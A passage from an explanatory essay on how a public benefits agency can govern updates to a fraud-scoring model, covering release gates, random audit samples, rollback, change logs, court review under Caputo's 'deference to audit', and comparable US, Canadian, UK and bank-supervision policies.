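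The effective decision rule can change even when the model file is provably unchanged. The agency may have changed the threshold, the claim form or the number of reviews it can carry out. A language model may also depend on a retriever, a separate program that finds documents for it to read. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures how many individual queries get worse when the retriever is replaced. The agency should therefore sign the whole configuration, including thresholds, prompts, input definitions and the retriever's index.

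It should also test what the running system does. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a small language-model system that makes both checks before a release. The running copy must report the right digest and agree with the tested copy on at least 75% of up to eight tasks. This allows the two copies to differ on two tasks out of eight, so a benefits agency would need a much stricter test with far more cases.

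### A random sample without the model

Engstrom and Ho propose prospective benchmarking to check whether a tool is still right about current claims, which comparing versions doesn't reveal. An agency sets aside a random sample of cases for people to decide in the usual way, without the tool. For a random set of cases, for example, the Social Security Administration could switch off the software that checks draft decisions, then compare the results with and without it.

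Suppose the benefits agency picks 200 claims a month at random. The model scores them, and caseworkers check each one fully without seeing the scores. If, over three months, the scores imply that 12% of the claims contain errors but caseworkers find errors in 18%, the model is probably out of date, since the margin of error on 600 claims is about three points. After a year, the sample would include about 480 irregular earners. If a quarter of their claims contained errors, the agency could estimate that rate to within about four points, which would help it judge whether the extra reviews under version 2 were justified.

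The sample is also useful as training data because the model didn't choose it. It can break the feedback loop in which an agency finds errors only where it already looks. Engstrom and Ho add that it gives the agency a standard to hold an outside supplier to, even without access to the supplier's code. It also keeps staff in practice at deciding cases themselves.

Version 1 would have sent about 40 of the 200 claimants for review, so the other 160 or so face a check they would otherwise have avoided. The checks also use a tenth of the agency's monthly review capacity.

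Caseworkers may not be fully independent of the tool either. Engstrom and Ho warn that staff who have worked with it may look only for the problems it usually flags. They suggest including people with substantial experience from before the tool was introduced, but an agency will have fewer such people every year. Staff who fear for their jobs might also work unusually hard to outperform the software, while supporters might try to match it. Engstrom and Ho think reviewing cases in teams would make this less likely.

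### Rollback

Rollback means restoring an earlier version after an update goes wrong. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, each release records the release it came from. A single command restores that earlier release, and will not run if no earlier release exists.

Restoring the model file may not be enough. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* recommends restoring everything the old version depended on, including input definitions and search indexes. If the tax office has rescaled its employer ratings since version 1 went out of use, version 1 will treat the new ratings as if they were on the old scale. Tallam's experiment suggests that if an agent stores memories, the agency has to restore those too. The agency therefore has to store complete configurations and practise restoring them.

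A rollback is also an update. Restoring version 1 would change the outcome of about 1,200 claims a month, just as the switch to version 2 did, and version 1 may have become less accurate since it was replaced. But in an emergency, the agency may reasonably restore it first and explain afterwards.

Rollback can't undo past decisions or compensate the people they harmed. If version 2 ran for three months before version 1 was restored, 1,800 people would have faced a review that version 1 would have spared them, and another 1,800 would have avoided a review that version 1 would have required. Some of the first group may have waited weeks for rent money. Others may have given up on their claims because they couldn't find the documents a caseworker asked for.

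To put things right, the agency would have to run the three months of claims through both versions, identify the people affected, and write to them or reopen their cases. It can do this only if it kept the inputs and outputs at the time. It should also mark the results of version 2's reviews in its training data. Otherwise version 3 may learn from the pattern of reviews the agency has just rejected.

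### Who sets the limits?

Version 2 failed the gate because the agency had limited churn to 5% and changes in each group's review rate to 5 points. With limits of 15% and 20 points, it would have passed with the same results. *AgentDevel* (2026) proposes a release process for AI agents based on counting individual answers that get better or worse, but it explicitly declines to set universal thresholds. Zhang and colleagues' guarantees likewise apply only after someone has chosen the groups and tolerances.

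The other controls involve similar choices. Somebody has to pick α, which sets how much weight an old decision gets relative to new evidence. Somebody also has to decide whether to prohibit the use of nationality, and how many honest claimants should face a random check so that the agency can monitor its model. Engstrom and Ho leave open who should decide to revise or withdraw a tool when the benchmark reveals a problem.

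Statistics can inform these decisions, for example by estimating how many errors the agency would miss under a cap of 30%. But they can't determine how many missed errors the agency should accept to spare a seasonal worker a review. An engineer who enters the cap in a settings file is making review policy, whether or not anyone authorised them to.

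## Who should authorise, announce and audit updates?

To stop engineers from making review policy in a settings file, the agency has to decide in advance who may approve an update, whom to tell about it and who checks the results. Caputo's proposed duties for US federal agencies cover all three. Government policies in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom and guidance for American banks already contain weaker versions of some of these duties.

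### The dossier and the change log

Under Caputo's proposal, an agency that relies on an AI system to make rules or decide cases would add a "Model and System Dossier" to its administrative record. The dossier would explain what the system does, how far staff can depart from its output, where its training data came from, how well it works for different groups and how the agency will detect drift. It would be much longer for a system that recommends refusing disability benefits than for one that sorts incoming mail.

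The change log and the description of who is responsible for the system are the parts most relevant to updates. The log records each retraining, new data source or change in how the agency processes inputs and outputs, with the reason for it. The description identifies who owns the system, who can authorise changes, who reviews the system's performance and where staff should report problems. The agency wouldn't need a public procedure for every entry in the log, because Caputo reserves notice for material changes.

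A log like this can easily become useless paperwork. An engineer could write "retrained on last year's reviews to improve accuracy", which truthfully states what changed and why but leaves out the extra reviews of irregular earners. The entry for version 2 should therefore also give the results (1,200 changed outcomes a month and a rise from 25% to 40% for irregular earners) and name the official who accepted them.

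The dossier would be part of the administrative record, so people who sued the agency could use it to argue that the agency hadn't tested the system properly or had ignored a fault it knew about.

### Deference to audit

Judges aren't equipped to evaluate an algorithm directly. They could ask the agency to explain the model's outputs in ordinary legal terms, but Caputo thinks this encourages explanations made up after the fact and doesn't show whether the system works.

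Caputo would have courts ask whether the agency had rigorously audited its system. The agency would have to produce the dossier, test the system's performance, try to make it fail, keep monitoring it and logging changes, and get independent confirmation that it had met the audit standards. If it did all this, the court would presume that the technical parts of its action were reasonable, which Caputo calls "deference to audit". A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the agency's tests had missed, but a general claim that AI is untrustworthy wouldn't be enough.

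Current law discourages agencies from measuring the effects of an update. If courts adopted Caputo's approach, agencies would have better incentives, because those that measured the effects would gain some protection and those that didn't would face closer scrutiny.

Courts could apply the presumption too broadly. An audit might show that version 2 is more accurate and that irregular earners' claims contain more errors, but it would not show that 40% of these people should face a review. A court should therefore defer to the audit on the error rate and still ask the agency to justify the review rate.

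### Who would do the auditing?

Caputo wants several kinds of auditor to work together. An internal unit in each agency would set requirements for the agency's dossiers and check whether staff have met them. GAO and the agencies' inspectors general would investigate from outside that unit. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI, could decide what a dossier for a particular use should contain. A central office, modelled on the White House office that reviews major regulations, would focus on systems that affect many people or operate in sensitive areas such as benefits and immigration.

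Some of these auditors would depend on the people they audit. Caputo acknowledges that internal auditors may lack independence or share the blind spots of the team that built the system. A White House office would be independent of the agency but not of the President, who may want the policy an update produces. Putting the auditors in a separate agency may not solve this, because in June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled the 1935 decision that let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the President. GAO seems the best choice for politically sensitive audits because it works for Congress, though Caputo notes that outside auditors would need more technical capacity than they have now.

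Auditors can also rely less on the agency by testing the system themselves instead of reading about it. GAO could run each new version on its own set of 500 reference claims, which it would keep from the agency so that nobody there could tune a model to pass.

### What could a court order?

Suppose a court rules that the agency adopted version 2 unlawfully, after the model has been in use for three months. Setting aside every decision from that period would force the agency to redo 30,000 claims, most of which would have come out the same under version 1. Caputo points out that such an order could leave many people in limbo even though the flaw never harmed them. For a procedural fault, it may be enough to leave the decisions in force and send the matter back to the agency. If the model had systematically refused benefits to eligible people, the court might have to set the decisions aside.

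A court could also order the agency to correct a specific failing, or require outside audits if the problems were widespread. If the agency had kept complete records, the court could order it to reopen the cases of the 1,800 people whom version 2 sent to review but version 1 would not have.

Suppliers may object that a lawsuit would expose their trade secrets. Caputo proposes a protective order, which would let the judge and the challengers' experts see the confidential material but keep it from the public. The dossier would also have to explain what the supplier had withheld and why. Caputo argues that a system too secret for anyone to evaluate shouldn't make decisions that affect people's rights.

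That seems right, and the conflict is often smaller than suppliers suggest. A supplier can have good reasons to keep a model's weights or training data secret. But the proportion of irregular earners the agency reviews describes the agency's own decisions, so the agency can publish it without revealing anything about how the supplier built the model.

### What governments and bank supervisors ask for now

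Existing policies differ on whether an update triggers any duty and on who learns of the update. None gives the people affected a direct way to enforce such a duty.

| Who the policy covers | What an update triggers | Who learns about it | Can affected people enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | A reassessment, if the change is a "significant modification" | Mainly officials inside the agency | No |
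| Canadian federal departments | A new impact assessment, if the change is significant | The public, through a government website | They can challenge a decision, but the Treasury Board secretariat oversees compliance |
| UK central government | Nothing automatic, only advice to keep the public record up to date | The public, if the department revises its record | The guidance gives them no means to |
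| Large US banks | Possibly a new validation, which the bank decides on | People inside the bank | No |

### The United States: a signature inside the agency

The main US policy is memorandum M-25-21, the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It sets extra requirements for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. It presumes that AI for detecting fraud against government services is high-impact if the agency uses its output as a principal basis for such decisions, even when a person makes the final decision. The benefits model would therefore probably count as high-impact.

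Before using such a system, the agency must complete an impact assessment that sets out how it will reassess the system after a significant modification. A reviewer from the same agency, who had no part in developing the system, comments on the assessment. An official then reads the comments and signs to accept the risk. If a system doesn't meet the minimum requirements, the agency must stop using it, unless its chief AI officer has waived them.

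The signature makes this fairly close to an accountable choice. But the memorandum defines a significant modification as one that makes earlier evaluations, training or documentation "misleading to users, overseers, or individuals affected by the system", so an agency can avoid reassessment more easily if its original assessment was vague. An agency that recorded a 25% review rate for irregular earners would have to reassess version 2, because that figure is now badly wrong, but one that recorded only the overall rate of 20% could argue that its documents were still accurate.

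The public sees very little of this process. Agencies publish an annual inventory of their AI uses and summaries of any waivers, but the memorandum doesn't require them to publish the impact assessment or announce an update. It also states that it creates no rights for the public, so someone who loses a benefit can't use it to make the agency reassess its model, although they should have access to human review and an appeal "when appropriate". Caputo would make the dossier a statutory requirement so that courts could enforce it.

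### Does the US inventory show that agencies comply?

Agencies reported 3,611 uses in the 2025 inventory, more than twice the 1,757 they reported for 2024, according to the Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*. They had deployed or piloted 1,818 of the 3,611. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of the 445 high-impact uses.

FedScoop found substantial variation in how agencies disclose high-impact uses. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial register based on the published data, calculates that for each required safeguard, about seven in ten of the 41 agencies stated nothing. Some of those agencies may have no high-impact systems to report, and others may have done the work but left the field blank. Agencies also describe their own systems, so a completed field doesn't prove that anyone carried out a proper test. GAO or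 an inspector general would have to examine the systems and files to find out what was done.

Even a complete inventory wouldn't be much help in tracking updates. It lists uses of AI, and agencies only have to revise it once a year. A model that an agency retrained every three months could keep the same entry after each update. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* recommends better inventories. For high-impact systems, one useful addition would be the date and main effects of the latest update.

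### Canada: a published assessment

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that make or support administrative decisions, including systems that only give an officer a score. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists estimating the probability of fraud as an example. The guide also requires a new and updated impact assessment when a department significantly modifies a system.

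The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risks and 41 about safeguards. Departments publish the results and must review, approve and update the assessment on a schedule and when the system's functions or scope change. The approval requirement is a useful addition, since an older text of the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* mentioned only reviewing and updating. On the form, departments are also asked to name the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme.

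It is unclear whether version 2 would count as a significant modification. Under the guide, retraining a system from before April 2020 does not bring it under the directive if the retraining "does not significantly impact the analytical capabilities or functioning" of the system. A department might apply the same standard to newer systems. It could then conclude that nothing significant had changed, because version 2 has the same function as version 1 and covers the same claimants.

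A new assessment might not reveal the change either. The questionnaire covers the kind of decision, the data and the possible harm to different groups, and most of those answers would be the same for both versions. The tool also deducts 15% from the risk score if the department's answers about safeguards earn at least 60 of the 75 available points. A system with 90 of the 169 risk points (53%) would then drop to 76.5 points (45%), which moves it from "high impact" to "moderate impact", where the directive requires less. The deduction is reasonable if the safeguards work, but a department fills in the questionnaire about its own system.

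### The United Kingdom: a public record

The UK government requires its central departments to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public. Under a UK government policy paper, this covers both new tools and those already in use. By May 2025 departments had published more than 50 records, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025).

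Each record under the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023) identifies a senior responsible owner by job title, preferably someone accountable for how the organisation uses the tool, not just for building it. The government also keeps old versions of each record in a public archive, so outsiders can compare them. But the standard, in an edition that seems to predate the May 2025 revision, only recommended that teams review their records every few months and didn't require a new record after an update.

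The sanctions are also weak. Departments that want approval for certain large or risky projects have to explain how they are meeting the commitment to publish, but the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025) says that answering "no" won't lead to automatic rejection.

A detailed record could still help claimants in court because, under *Lumba*, departments must normally follow their published policies. If the department had committed in the record to reviewing about 25% of irregular earners, claimants could argue that version 2 departed from published policy. They would have nothing to compare version 2 with if the record stated only that the model "helps prioritise claims".

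### Banks: an independent challenge, but no duty

American bank supervisors have advised banks on managing models since at least 2011. The current version of their advice is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued that April with two other supervisors. Its most useful idea for public agencies is "effective challenge", a critical review by experts who do more than receive the developers' conclusions. These experts need enough knowledge to question a model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed.

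The reviewer under M-25-21 has less power than a bank's reviewer, because another official decides whether to act on the reviewer's comments. A benefits agency could follow the banks' example by letting the reviewer block a release until a more senior official overrules the objection in writing.

But the bank guidance doesn't require independent approval of every model change. It recommends validating a model before first use, with later validation depending on factors such as the scope of the changes. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and excludes generative AI and AI agents. Supervisors won't criticise a bank just for not following it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of the law. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the supervisor of national banks, also withdrew older guidance on credit scoring and announced plans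 to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

The guidance also has a different purpose. It defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. A lending model that turned away more seasonal workers without costing the bank money might not count as a risk under this definition, although other laws could still apply.

### A graded scheme for the benefits agency

Public agencies could combine the best parts of these policies. The following scheme is one way to do this for the agency with 10,000 claims a month. It compares each update with the last version the agency announced and uses the same limits as the release gate.

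| Step | When it applies | What the agency does | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | Churn is at most 5% and no group's review rate changes by more than 5 points | Records the change, the reason and the results | Head of the model team |
| Notice with reasons | The update exceeds either limit | Publishes the expected effects and the reasons 30 days before release | Head of review policy |
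| Full public procedure | A group's review rate more than doubles and exceeds the 5-point limit, or the agency wants to change the limits themselves | Publishes a proposal, takes comments, answers them and explains its decision | Head of the agency |

The routine recalibration that left the same 2,000 claims under review would need only a log entry. Version 2 exceeds both limits, so the head of review policy would have to sign and publish a notice. If the next retraining raised the review rate for irregular earners from 25% to 55% instead of 40%, the agency would have to consult the public first. A sharp fall in one group's review rate would need only a notice, unless it made another group's rate more than double, so most people would get relief without waiting for public comments.

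These numbers are only illustrations, and the agency should choose its own through the full procedure. US law wouldn't currently require a federal benefits agency to adopt such a scheme, because of the exemption for benefits, but the agency could do so voluntarily.

Someone outside the agency would also need to check that staff had put updates in the right category. An inspector general could test every update that needed a notice and a random sample of those the model team had only logged. If the team didn't know which entries the inspector would choose, it would have a reason to record all of them honestly.

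### Would notices help people cheat?

The UK guidance warns that details about a fraud-detection tool could help people avoid it. It recommends limiting technical detail while still publishing how the tool fits into the overall decision. This is sensible, because a fraudster who learned from a notice that the model flags claims filed within two days of a change of address could wait until the third day. A notice that the agency reviews 40% of irregular earners would help them much less.

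A dishonest claimant might respond by claiming to have a steady income, but that would be another false statement, which the agency could check against an employer's records. Some changes in behaviour would be useful. If the notice said that missing payslips often led to a review, honest claimants could send their payslips with the claim.

The agency could give its auditor the full list of inputs and publish only the group results. Claimants would have to rely partly on the auditor, but that's better than asking them to trust the agency alone.

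### Officials who blame the model

An official may welcome more reviews of irregular earners but not want to defend the increase. If the increase comes from retraining, the official can say that the model found the pattern. Caputo calls this "value laundering", in which an opaque system makes a political choice look technically neutral. The proposed safeguard is to make agencies explain the value judgements in their systems, such as which error rates they tolerate.

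In the benefits example, the notice would have to justify the burden on claimants as well as the model's accuracy. Suppose 300 of the 800 reviews of irregular earners find an error. The other 500 people made correct claims and still had to go through a review. The head of review policy would have to explain why finding the 300 errors justified that burden, and couldn't do so just by saying that the model is more accurate.

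Officials might also avoid responsibility by not looking at the results. The scheme makes this harder because nobody may release an update before recording how it affects each group. But officials can fall into signing notices without reading them. Caputo suggests monitoring how often caseworkers reject an AI system's recommendations, since a caseworker who never rejects one may not be checking them. The agency could monitor its senior officials in the same way. If the head of review policy signed 40 notices in a row, each within minutes of receiving it, an auditor should ask whether that person had read them.

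### Will audits become cheaper?

All of this could add to the procedural burden that already makes government slow. Caputo takes this objection seriously and writes that audit costs have to grow more slowly than the complexity of the systems. If they rise in proportion to it, the proposal fails, in Caputo's view, because the dossier is just another layer of procedure.

Suppose an agency takes 100 hours to audit its current benefits model, then replaces the model with a system ten times as complex. The next audit will take 1,000 hours if audit time rises in proportion to complexity, or about 316 hours if it rises with the square root of complexity.

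Caputo expects auditing costs to grow slowly because checking an answer is generally easier than producing it, and auditors can automate a test and reuse it for other systems. Reference cases support this to some extent, because an auditor can run the same 500 claims through a simple points table or a large neural network and compare the outputs in the same way.

Other checks may come to require more work. An auditor who examines every pair of characteristics, such as irregular income and a recent change of address, has 45 pairs to test if there are 10 characteristics and 190 if there are 20. Computers can do most of the calculations, but people still have to decide which differences matter and whether the agency's reasons for them are good enough.

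Settling this requires records of how much work audits take. Agencies could start by noting in the change log how many hours each audit took and how many inputs and groups the auditors tested.
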